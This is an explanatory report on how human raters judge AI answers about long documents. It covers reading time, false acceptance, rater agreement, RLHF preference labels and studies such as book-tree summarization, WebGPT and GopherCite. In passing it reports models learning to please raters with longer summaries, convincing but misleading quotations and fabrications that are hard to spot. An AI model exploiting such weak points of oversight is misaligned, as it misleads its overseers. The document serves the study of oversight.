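# How Human Raters Judge Answers Based on Documents Too Long to Read

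## What must a rater do, and why can the source not simply be read?

Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on people called raters to judge what the models write. In research papers, raters are also called annotators, labelers, evaluators or assessors. Developers train models on raters' choices, and researchers use raters' verdicts to measure how often a model is right. Rating is fairly easy when the question is short and the answer well known, but it becomes hard when the answer must be based on a source (a particular text or set of texts) such as a novel, a case file, a patient's record or a pile of web pages. An answer based on a source is called a grounded answer, and its faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports its statements. Raters can't judge faithfulness without knowing what the source contains, and they often don't have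 time to find out.

### One comparison, done in full

Suppose a rater sees the question "Why did the agency miss its housing target?", a government report of about 7,500 words, and two answers. Answer A names two causes and puts the cost of the delay at $4 million. Answer B names the same causes in smoother prose and adds that the agency's director had warned of the shortfall a year earlier. The report contains the $4 million figure and nothing about a warning, but the rater does not know that yet. The rater has to pick the better answer, and that choice is recorded as a preference label.

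To check two answers fully, a rater must first find the source passages that bear on each statement in them. This search is slow. In *TROVE*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had eight graduate students trace 5,199 sentences from summaries and answers back to their source sentences. The students needed about 510 hours, or roughly six minutes a sentence, even though OpenAI's GPT-4o model had already proposed source sentences for them to review.

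Then the rater has to decide whether the passages support the statement. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of support: quotation, where the answer copies the source's wording in whole or part; compression, where it paraphrases or summarizes; and inference, where the statement follows logically from the source. *GenProve* (2026) uses nearly the same list and describes an inference as a fact that the source implies without stating it. A rater can find a quotation with a text search, but a paraphrase may share no keyword with the passage behind it, and an inference may draw on several passages. In the English texts that Zhu and colleagues used, a sentence had just under two supporting source sentences on average.

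Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, show that the word "supported" can cover several different relations between an answer and its source. They gave four commercial AI systems a paragraph about a fictional company, Acme, with the sentence "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked for its revenue. One system repeated the figure, another quoted it with its surrounding words, and another rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumed that the user meant total revenue. All four answers have support. But if the user asks whether Acme is doing well, no single line gives the answer, which depends on what "well" means. Sarkar and colleagues therefore propose separate labels for deduction, for induction and for support that holds only under an added assumption. They have not yet tested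 whether raters can apply such labels consistently.

Last, the rater must check what the answers left out. A rater could confirm every statement in answer A and still not know that the report names a third cause and treats it as the main one. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people to judge AI summaries of recent novels they had already read for pleasure, 26 in all. The readers frequently complained that summaries omitted key events, details or themes, and the researchers found that even the strongest models gave too much space to the ends of the books. A rater who had read only the summaries could not have noticed these problems.

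### Why a false statement costs more to check

A rater can confirm a simple true statement by finding one good passage, such as the line with the $4 million figure in answer A. The director's warning in answer B has no such line. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) defines a factual error as a statement that either contradicts the source or is not stated, heavily implied or logically entailed by it. A rater who happens on the right passage can establish a contradiction quickly, but strictly speaking, only a search of the whole text can establish that a statement is unsupported.

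If the passage that confirms a statement is equally likely to be anywhere in a source of *L* words, a rater who reads from the first page reaches it after *L*/2 words on average, but must read all *L* words to conclude that no such passage exists. Keyword search shortens both tasks, but a search for "warned" would miss a passage that says "raised concerns". Krishna and colleagues' raters also searched for synonyms, and they had to go through the source thoroughly before they could confidently mark a statement incorrect.

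In Kim and colleagues' study, one summary of a novel stated that a character named Patricia learns of a stolen manuscript and confronts June, who sold it. The reader rejected this because "Patricia never confronts June", an objection that can be checked only against the whole book. Of the 205 unfaithful statements the researchers analyzed, 37% directly contradicted the text, while 50% took indirect reasoning to reject.

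True statements are harder to tell from false ones when they are broad. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, collected pairs of claims about novels, one true and one false, and asked readers how much of the book a person would need to tell them apart. For 12% of the 121 pairs they examined, one or two sentences were enough. Another 40% took a longer passage, and 48% took reasoning over the entire book. Confirming a true claim that depends on the entire book also takes a lot of reading. One of Kim and colleagues' readers remarked that the only accurate citation for a claim about an author's style would be the whole book.

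Research projects often limit how long raters may search. In *FEVER* (2018), a widely used collection of claims with verdicts from Wikipedia, the label "not enough info" meant that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, but the instructions advised raters to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), raters labeled a medical claim unverifiable if three minutes of searching turned up no evidence, then recorded how confident they were that a longer search would find some. That question is sensible because a verdict of "no support" under a time limit may only mean that the rater ran out of time.

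### How long the reading takes

Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 17,887 participants and found an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, well below the popular figure of 300 (reported in Warren, 2019). The table applies that speed to four kinds of source. The lengths of the stories and government reports are averages that Krishna and colleagues give for two collections used in summarization research, and the novel's length is the average for books in Karpinska and colleagues' study.

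| Source | Length in words | Reading time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction story (SQuALITY collection) | 5,194 | 22 minutes |
| Government report (GovReport collection) | 7,551 | 32 minutes |
| Novel | 98,587 | 6 hours 54 minutes |
| One million tokens | 600,000 to 800,000 | 42 to 56 hours |

A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or a piece of one. The last row uses the rate in Google's *Understand and count tokens*, 60 to 80 English words for every 100 tokens. Commercial models now commonly accept inputs of that size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for that model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a context window of one million. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens with eight average-length English novels. A rater would need more than a working week to read that much for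 a single question.

These times are for reading alone. Brysbaert included only studies in which people read for fun or comprehension and left out those that required memorization or other challenges, so a rater who reads to check things will probably go slower. Even a fast reader, at 300 words a minute, would need 25 minutes to read the government report.

Checking adds to the reading time and can take longer than the reading itself. Kim and colleagues' readers, who already knew their novels, took about 11 hours to judge five summaries of one book, while reading a book of that length takes about six and a half hours. They averaged between five and six minutes a statement, close to the pace of the graduate students who traced sentences for Zhu and colleagues.

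The reading time per judgment depends on how many judgments a rater makes about the same document. A rater who compares one pair of answers per government report spends the full 32 minutes reading for one label. If the same rater judges 20 pairs about one report, the reading takes less than two minutes per pair. Even with this saving, Kim and colleagues call it infeasible, in cost and in time, to have people read whole books only to judge summaries. They instead hired people who had already read the books on their own. This works for new novels, but it is hard to imagine finding raters who have already read a stranger's medical record.

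Many researchers leave the check out. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of such summaries. 20 of the papers described human evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive. In *BooookScore* (2023), a study of book-length summaries, raters marked confusing passages without seeing the book. The researchers did not directly evaluate faithfulness, citing the length of the sources.

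### Accuracy, false acceptance and agreement

Suppose that experts with unlimited time have established which of 100 answers are right. A hurried rater then accepts or rejects each one:

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (80) | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong answers (20) | 14 | 6 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct, here (76 + 6) / 100, or 82%. The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as correct, here 14 / 20, or 70%. When most answers are right, a rater can have high accuracy and still accept most of the wrong ones. A rater who accepted all 100 answers unread would have an accuracy of 80%, almost as high as that of the rater in the table, and a false acceptance rate of 100%. The share of right answers can be even higher in real data. Kim and colleagues' readers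 found 91% of the statements in summaries by Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model of 2024, to be faithful, so a rater who accepted every statement would have agreed with the readers 91% of the time.

Often nobody has established the right answers, so researchers report inter-rater agreement, which measures how often or how closely different raters give the same judgment, instead of accuracy. Suppose three raters skim the same opening pages and fill in the table above identically. They agree on all 100 answers, but they are all wrong on 14 of them, and a majority vote corrects none of those errors. Voting can also fail when raters make mistakes independently. If each of three raters independently has a 70% chance of accepting a wrong answer, the majority accepts it 78% of the time. Voting lowers the false acceptance rate only when each rater's own rate is below 50%. At 30% each, the majority's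 rate is 22%.

Papers usually report agreement with a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the chance level. The three skimming raters would score 1. Zhu and colleagues report kappas of 0.60 to 0.74 for which source sentences lie behind a statement and 0.49 to 0.62 for the kind of support, so their students agreed more on where the evidence was than on the kind of support it gave. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so they could also report accuracy, which was 93% alongside a kappa of 0.71.

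A study's design can also cause all its raters to miss the same evidence. In *VeriTrail* (2025), raters labeled 560 claims, and the researchers showed them only the 9 or 10 articles associated with each claim to avoid overloading them. The majority's label became the final one for 81% of the claims. Limiting the reading was reasonable, but if the decisive sentence was in another article, every rater would have missed it and the agreement figure would still have looked fine.

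### From preference labels to scores

Training a model takes numbers, and a preference label is only a choice between two answers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. In the notation of *Users as Annotators* (2025), each answer *i* has a hidden score $r_i$, and the probability that a rater prefers answer *i* to answer *j* is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

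The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer's score is 1 higher, and 88% when it is 2 higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' labels most probable. If 70 of 100 raters prefer answer B to answer A, B's fitted score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

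Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers use this method, known as RLHF, to train a language model that can already follow users' questions. They collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, which predicts a score of this kind for any new answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF was central to ChatGPT's success, and Lambert describes it as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks where a program can verify the result.

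The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people make them under time pressure and may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for whether anyone opened the source. Answer B leads by 0.85 whether those 70 raters chose it because of its smoother prose and its invented warning from the director, or because they had all read the report and found B more faithful.

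## How have developers collected human feedback on answers about long texts?

Developers can avoid the reading burden by choosing texts short enough for raters to read in full. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Their models took in at most 512 tokens, which is 300 to 400 words at Google's token-to-word rate and takes less than two minutes to read. A rater saw the whole post and two summaries, each under 48 tokens.

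Raters first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the post might overlook. Then they read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on the earlier ones: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style.

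Because accuracy came third, a rater could follow the instructions and still prefer an inaccurate summary. In one post, a woman wrote about her anxiety before shopping for a wedding dress, years after her mother had left. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite said, and mentioned her worries about the bridal party. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Even when raters have read the source, their preference doesn't reliably show which summary is more faithful to it.

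### Quality checks, agreement and length

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters closely because labelers in an earlier project had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. New raters did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, the team drew 10 to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool to compare raters, and dismissed the lowest performers.

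On the comparisons with the most researcher labels, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Over the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers about 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Taking a majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time, perhaps because one had noticed something the other had missed, or because one simply persuaded the other.

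The team defined a good summary as one it judged to be good, so the goal was for raters to agree with the researchers. Some evidence also suggests that raters noticed faults when they had the whole text. On news articles, they preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary that came with it. The researchers looked through 143 of these comparisons and found 20 with a strong preference for the opening sentences. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it added information not in the article.

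Length was harder to deal with. The team used only posts whose original summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but the models still learned to write longer summaries than people had, because raters preferred them. To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the raters' choices. It amounts to the Bradley-Terry formula with one more term:

$$P(A > B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + b \ln(L_A / L_B))}}$$

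Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are scores for the two systems that wrote the summaries, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the summaries' lengths, and $b$ measures how strongly length affects the choice. When the lengths are equal, the last term is zero and the choice depends only on the scores. With this correction, the larger feedback-trained model's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%, so length explained some of the preference but not most of it. The correction may be too large, since a longer summary can win because it covers more of the post.

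### Summaries of summaries

Stiennon and colleagues remarked that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice, because one only has to read the article. Inaccuracies in a summary of a novel are harder to notice, because the novel takes much longer to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models on books, mostly fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Neither the models, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, nor the raters could handle a whole book at once.

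The team turned each book into a tree of short tasks. A program cut the text into chunks, at chapter breaks or other gaps where possible, and a model summarized each chunk. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries in order, and the model summarized the result. They repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained, which usually took three rounds. For each task, or node, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, so it had some idea of what had happened before.

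| Level of the tree | Text to summarize | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom, about 200 nodes a book | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Second, about 20 nodes a book | 10 to 13 summaries from the bottom level | 192 tokens |
| Higher, up to the whole book | Up to 8 summaries from the level below | 384 tokens |

To collect a preference label, Wu and colleagues picked a node, had the model write two summaries of its text, and asked a rater which was better. At the bottom level, the rater compared the two summaries with a passage from the book. At every higher level, the rater compared them with a set of model-written summaries, and the researchers told raters to consider only that set, not the part of the book it covered.

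Raters were told to judge summaries on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Higher in the tree, they were also to judge abstraction, meaning that a summary should, where possible, describe larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, raters were to prefer the one that made better use of its tokens. The researchers found that, with this instruction, length had no significant effect on ratings, so they did not need a statistical correction like the one for the Reddit summaries.

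This made labels quick to collect. A rater needed about two and a half minutes to read a bottom-level passage and a minute and a half to compare two summaries of it. Raters usually made three comparisons per passage, which brought the time per label down to 1.8 minutes. Reading a full book took a labeler more than 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took over an hour more. From these times, the researchers estimated that collecting data on full books directly would take over 50 times more labor per data point. The labor behind their roughly 100,000 labels and written examples would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 books.

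The estimate assumes that each reading of a book yields one summary. Wu and colleagues accept that using one reading for several summaries could save a lot of time, but they found it difficult to get contractors to write several distinct summaries of the same book.

### What readers of the whole book found

Judging the final summaries still required people who had read the books. The researchers chose 40 of the most popular books of 2020, none of which the models had seen in training, and had two labelers read each one. Each labeler wrote a summary, then rated the models' summaries and the other labeler's on a scale from 1 to 7.

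Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Because human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, the paper describes the model as matching human quality for about 5% of books. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's, often reading like lists of events and leaving out important details. For example, the best-rated model summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* opened with his election in 2008, while the best human summary began with his youth in Hawaii and covered his marriage and early career.

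Whole-book summaries also received ratings well below those of summaries at individual nodes. The researchers attribute this to errors that built up from level to level. A node's rater could not see most of these errors. In one of the researchers' examples, a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* has someone asking for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was a marriage proposal.

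A bottom-level rater with the same short passage could easily accept that summary. The next rater up treats the summary as part of the source, so a higher-level summary that repeats the proposal would count as accurate, while one that correctly mentioned a dance would look made up. A proposal that never happened can therefore reach the final summary even if every rater follows the rules and the false acceptance rate is low at every node.

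Omissions are just as hard to notice for raters who judge the upper levels. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details that together show growing love or resentment. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so these raters never see the theme. A clue in a mystery can be left out in the same way if its importance becomes clear only at the end.

Raters also agreed less on labels higher in the tree when they found the summaries they had to work from less coherent. This may be one reason training on the full tree worked no better than training on the first branch alone, though the researchers had no firm explanation. They had considered letting raters use the lower summaries as an aid and go back to the book when something looked wrong. They liked the idea but started with the simpler version, because their models could take in so little text and checking the book would have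 made the raters' task harder.

### Quoted excerpts in place of the source

Systems that answer questions from the web may draw on any page a search engine finds, rather than on a single book that can be divided into parts. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, copy extracts, and write a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Raters saw the question and two answers, each with its extracts. They did not have to do their own research, which the team thought would be difficult and subjective.

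The full procedure took about 10 minutes per pair. A rater read the first answer with its extracts, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for relevance and support. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable reference backed it up. The rater did the same for the second answer, compared the two on points such as unsupported information and coherence, and then chose the more useful one overall. In making that choice, the rater was to weigh unsupported information first.

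The reward model was trained only on the raters' final choice. For most of the project, raters could skip the other steps 90% of the time, and adding some of the judgments from those steps to the training data did not significantly improve the model. Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting half a match when only one of two people called a pair of answers equal. These figures are close to those for the Reddit summaries. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, so the reward model learned largely from a few people's judgments.

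Raters of DeepMind's GopherCite had even less to read. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had their model support each answer with one quotation, and software ensured that the quotation matched the page word for word. The model could draw on up to 4,096 tokens of web text. The rater saw the question, two answers, the quotation behind each, and the title of the page it came from. The researchers left out the page's address and told raters to use no information from outside the rating app.

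Raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were to prefer an answer that passed both checks over one that did not. If both answers or neither passed, raters could choose for themselves, though the instructions suggested favoring answers that were more helpful, took less reading or used more fluent English.

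Menick and colleagues screened raters strictly before hiring them to produce training data. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged, and only 24 passed by agreeing with the researchers at least 85% of the time. The final pool had 113 raters. The reward model learned from 33,242 pairs and, like the raters, received the quotation but not the page.

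A quotation can mislead even careful raters if it leaves out context. Suppose answer B, the one with the director's warning, had quoted a real line from the report, "The director warned of a shortfall." If the next line explained that the shortfall was in another agency's budget, every rater could follow the instructions correctly and still mark the answer as supported. Both teams recognized this problem. Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure rewards models for choosing references that raters find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also did not directly test whether WebGPT made up fewer facts than GPT-3, because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot.

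Some true statements have no suitable quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which a rater could confirm only from a list of every president's occupations. Statements about what a source does not contain have the same problem.

An answer can also be false even when its quotation supports it. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters accepted this as plausible and supported. On a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters saw the same answers without the quotations but next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged 22% both true and informative. The gap arose partly because the instructions did not prepare raters for slogans, satire or fiction.

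To compare WebGPT with the top-voted Reddit answers, Nakano and colleagues removed all references, including the excerpts, and told newly hired contractors to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious. These contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. In a separate test with references, raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time over those of people who had used the same browsing tool. The researchers consider the test with references more meaningful, partly because facts are hard to check without references, even with a search engine.

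### Training data that nobody has to read

Later developers often did without human feedback on long texts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes human annotation of long inputs as "largely impractical", and Meta relied mostly on synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, for long texts. Meta also trained the model on human preference labels using direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model, but used only data with short inputs at that stage.

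*How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes a simple way to make such data. The researchers had a small Llama 3 model write a question and answer about a snippet of a book, and combined these with full documents to form a long training example. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) uses a more elaborate process, in which several AI agents and a document search tool build the examples in steps. The researchers used this process to extend Llama 3 models to inputs of one million tokens, relying only on the models' ability to handle short inputs.

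The snippet method has the same weakness as the bottom level of the book tree. A model that sees only the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* could write the question "What does he ask her for?" and answer that he wants to marry her. The finished example would include the chapter that proves this answer wrong, but no one would have checked the answer against it.

A model can also replace the human rater and choose the better of two answers, which is called AI feedback. This is attractive for long sources because a model with a large enough context window can process the whole source for every comparison. Its choices still need checking, and for a novel that requires people who know the book, like the readers Kim and colleagues hired.

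Lambert describes current training as including tasks that a program can check, which need no rater. If the question is how much the delay cost the housing agency, a program can look for "$4 million" in the answer. It would pass both answer A and a version of answer B that gave the same figure, because it doesn't check the claim about the director's warning. This method doesn't work for a summary of a novel, which has no single correct wording for a program to look for.

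## What do raters read when time is short, and how often are they then wrong?

A rater with a long source and only a few minutes has to decide what to read. Preference labels don't record that decision, so researchers who want to study it have to log what raters read as well as which answer they choose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), by de Langis, Walker and colleagues, is apparently the first study to do this for annotators.

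### Where the mouse went

The team recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for hiring study participants, and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and compare 10 pairs of chatbot answers. Software blurred the text except around the mouse pointer, so participants had to move the pointer to read. It logged every movement. Eye-tracking, the usual way to record reading, needs special equipment and in-person visits. The dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three people. On average, a prompt and its two answers totaled 356 words, with 84 in the prompt and about 136 in each answer.

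Participants often chose without finishing the answers. They rarely skipped words near the beginning but skipped more as an answer went on, especially in the answer they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one. If answer B's invented warning from the director came in its last sentence, a rater who decided halfway through might never see it.

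In 54% of the judgments, participants went back to a section they had left. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of judgments, to the rejected answer in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose. de Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting. Other explanations also fit the log. For example, someone still undecided might return to one answer and then pick it because it is fresh in memory.

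Agreement between participants was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, on the same scale as kappa. People who disagreed read more slowly than people who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315, and went back and forth between the two answers more often. Two answers of similar quality could make people both hesitate and disagree, so slow reading probably didn't cause the disagreement.

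Participants read almost the same share of the words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%). The researchers write that skimming doesn't necessarily reduce quality, but they measured agreement, not accuracy, so this result doesn't show that skipping is harmless. Two raters who both skip the last sentence can agree about an answer whose only error is there.

These items had no long source. The closest thing was the prompt, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the available items. The blurring also slowed people down, which several pilot participants complained about. The two speeds above come to 178 and 190 words a minute, compared with Brysbaert's average of 238. Slower reading may have made participants skip more than they otherwise would. The study is good evidence that raters stop early even when the whole task is only a page long, but it can't show how they would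 divide their time between two answers and a 7,500-word report.

### Forty-five seconds with a story

Measuring error requires questions with known answers. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles of up to 6,000 words. They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. A writer would read a text in full, then write 10 questions about it, with four possible answers each.

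The researchers tested the questions on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They gave 148 workers a reading test and invited the 45 who passed to answer questions under two conditions. In the timed condition, workers could study the question and the options for as long as they liked before opening the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords, as Krishna and colleagues' raters did, and five more seconds to answer after the text disappeared. In the untimed condition, workers read the whole text and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes.

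| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| One reader, 45 seconds | 48.2% |
| One reader, no time limit | 91.2% |
| Majority of three new readers, no time limit | 93.5% |

At average speed, a person can read about 160 words in 40 seconds, or roughly 4% of a typical text in the collection. Some of the timed readers' correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a share *p* of them found the answer and the rest guessed at random, then

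$$p + \frac{1 - p}{4} = 0.482,$$

which gives a *p* of about 31%. The same calculation gives 88% for individual readers without a time limit. This is only a rough correction, because a reader who doesn't find the answer may still be able to rule out an option or two.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the low timed score. The researchers mixed in questions that readers could answer with a quick search, such as who spoke a certain line, and timed readers got 84% of those right. They also improved with practice, from 40% right on the real questions in the first round to 58% in the last, probably because they got better at searching.

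The question writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each clear question that most timed readers got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary questions. The individual score without a time limit is also slightly inflated, because those readers' own votes helped set the official answers. The majority score doesn't have this problem, because it comes from new readers whose votes didn't count toward the official answers.

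People answering QuALITY questions choose among four options rather than accept or reject a single answer, so their results don't give a false acceptance rate. Researchers have since used QuALITY in experiments closer to rating, including debates between AI models and a study by Wen and colleagues that gave people three minutes per judgment.

### Fifteen minutes with a longer document

More time doesn't help much if the document is longer too. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) contains 503 multiple-choice questions about novels, legal documents, financial reports, computer code and other long material. Half the questions came with more than 54,000 words. The researchers picked 24 reviewers according to their field and year of study, encouraged them to search the files, and let them answer "I don't know" after 15 minutes.

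The reviewers answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They gave up on 8%, so they chose a wrong answer for about 38%. They got 36% right on questions that drew on several documents, and only 22% on those about several academic texts. The official answers were mostly sound. The researchers checked 70 questions themselves and found 68 completely correct.

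The score is low partly because the questions were selected to be hard. If a reviewer answered a question correctly within three minutes, the writer had to make it harder. Reviewers sent back only 7% of submissions for being too easy, but writers knew the rule and earned more for hard questions, so they had probably avoided easy ones. A separate screening step had removed questions that three AI models all answered correctly. A rater with 15 minutes would do better on a more ordinary mix of questions.

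Most reviewers also stopped well before the 15 minutes were up. The median time was 8.9 minutes for a question about a single document and 6.1 minutes for one about several. At an average reading speed, 8.9 minutes is enough for about 2,100 words, or 4% of the typical single document. Reviewers earned a flat 25 yuan per question, which gave them a financial reason to move on, but the times alone don't show whether they stopped for that reason or because they believed they had found the answer.

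Reviewers got 47% right on texts under 32,000 words, 59% on texts of 32,000 to 128,000 words, and 54% on longer ones, so accuracy did not fall steadily with length. The comparison is loose because the three groups contained different kinds of questions. But extra pages plausibly matter less past a certain length, because someone with nine minutes has to rely on searching either way.

OpenAI's o1-preview model, released in 2024, scored 57.7% on the same questions. If those reviewers had judged its answers at the same pace, they would have been checking a model that was right slightly more often than they were.

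### Judging relevance against the clock

Search engine researchers have been timing people's judgments for longer. They hire assessors to decide whether a document is relevant to a topic, such as attacks by black bears. This is easier than judging faithfulness, because a single good passage can show that a document is relevant.

Without a time limit, people seem to stay accurate on longer documents by spending more time on them. In *Is relevance hard work?* (Villa and Halvey, 2013), 49 volunteers judged short, medium and long documents. They spent an average of 63 seconds on a short document, 87 on a medium one and 146 on a long one. They found longer documents more demanding and more frustrating, but their accuracy hardly changed (78%, 75% and 79%).

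In the master's thesis *The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior*, Rahbariasl (2018) set time limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds per article. The 48 participants, nearly all of them students, each judged 120 *New York Times* articles, half of them relevant. When the time ran out, the text disappeared and they had to decide whether the article was relevant. Participants saw some articles in full and others as excerpts, but the table covers only the full articles.

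| Time limit | Average time used | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.3 seconds | 69% | 64% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 14.1 seconds | 70% | 63% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 21.4 seconds | 72% | 62% | 22% |

(The last two columns are smoothed estimates, so they don't exactly reproduce the accuracy column.)

The time limit had little effect on accuracy, and the differences were not statistically significant. But with less time, participants accepted more irrelevant articles, and this effect was significant when Rahbariasl pooled full articles and excerpts. They also accepted slightly more relevant articles, which partly offset the extra errors in the accuracy figure. If time pressure affects raters of AI answers in the same way, a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss a rise in false acceptances.

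Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that crowd workers' judgments came closer to those of professional editors with a time limit than without one, and were best at 25 to 30 seconds per document. Perhaps a countdown keeps people's attention on the task. But a limit that suits a web page or a news article gives little guidance on how long someone needs with a case file.

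*Hear Me Out* (2023), a study of spoken documents, cites earlier work in which assessors' time per document rose only from about 10 seconds for 100 words to about 25 seconds for 1,000 words. At average reading speed, 25 seconds is enough for about 100 words, so they must have skimmed or skipped most of the longer documents. The paper also mentions two studies that found no significant correlation between length and time. If time doesn't increase with length, people must read a smaller share of longer documents closely.

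### Skimming and settling for enough

The psychologists Geoffrey Duggan and Stephen Payne gave people only enough time to read half of a text. People who skimmed the whole text remembered more of its important ideas than people who read just half of it, but they did no better on minor details or on inferences from the text. A rater who skims the housing report might therefore be able to confirm the two causes that both answers name, but could get a detail like the director's warning wrong.

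Duggan and Payne explain skimming as a form of satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. They propose that readers stay with a passage while they are learning enough from it, then skip ahead. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick used the same idea to explain careless answers to questionnaires. People may pick the first acceptable option, agree with whatever statement they are shown, or say that they don't know. Krosnick expected more of this when a question is hard and when people have less ability or motivation to answer well.

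A long source makes the rater's question harder, and raters paid a flat rate per judgment earn nothing extra for reading further, so the theory predicts that they will satisfice. The records fit this prediction: PreferRead's participants skipped the ends of answers, Bai and colleagues' reviewers stopped after six to nine minutes, and Rahbariasl's participants used about a third of their 60 seconds. But a rater who stops early because they have found the decisive passage isn't satisficing, and mouse logs and timers don't show which raters stopped for this reason and which were tired of reading.

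According to Rahbariasl's review of earlier work, Buchanan and Loizides found in 2007 that people form a first impression of whether a document is relevant and then use any further reading to confirm it. If raters do the same, extra time will help less than one might hope, because they will use it to look for support for their first impression rather than for errors.

However, *Relevance and Effort*, a study of how useful documents are to people who search, notes that paid judges can spend a long time on complex documents that ordinary users would abandon. Instructions, pay and supervision probably affect how long a rater persists, but none of the experiments above varied them.

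### Handing the task to a chatbot

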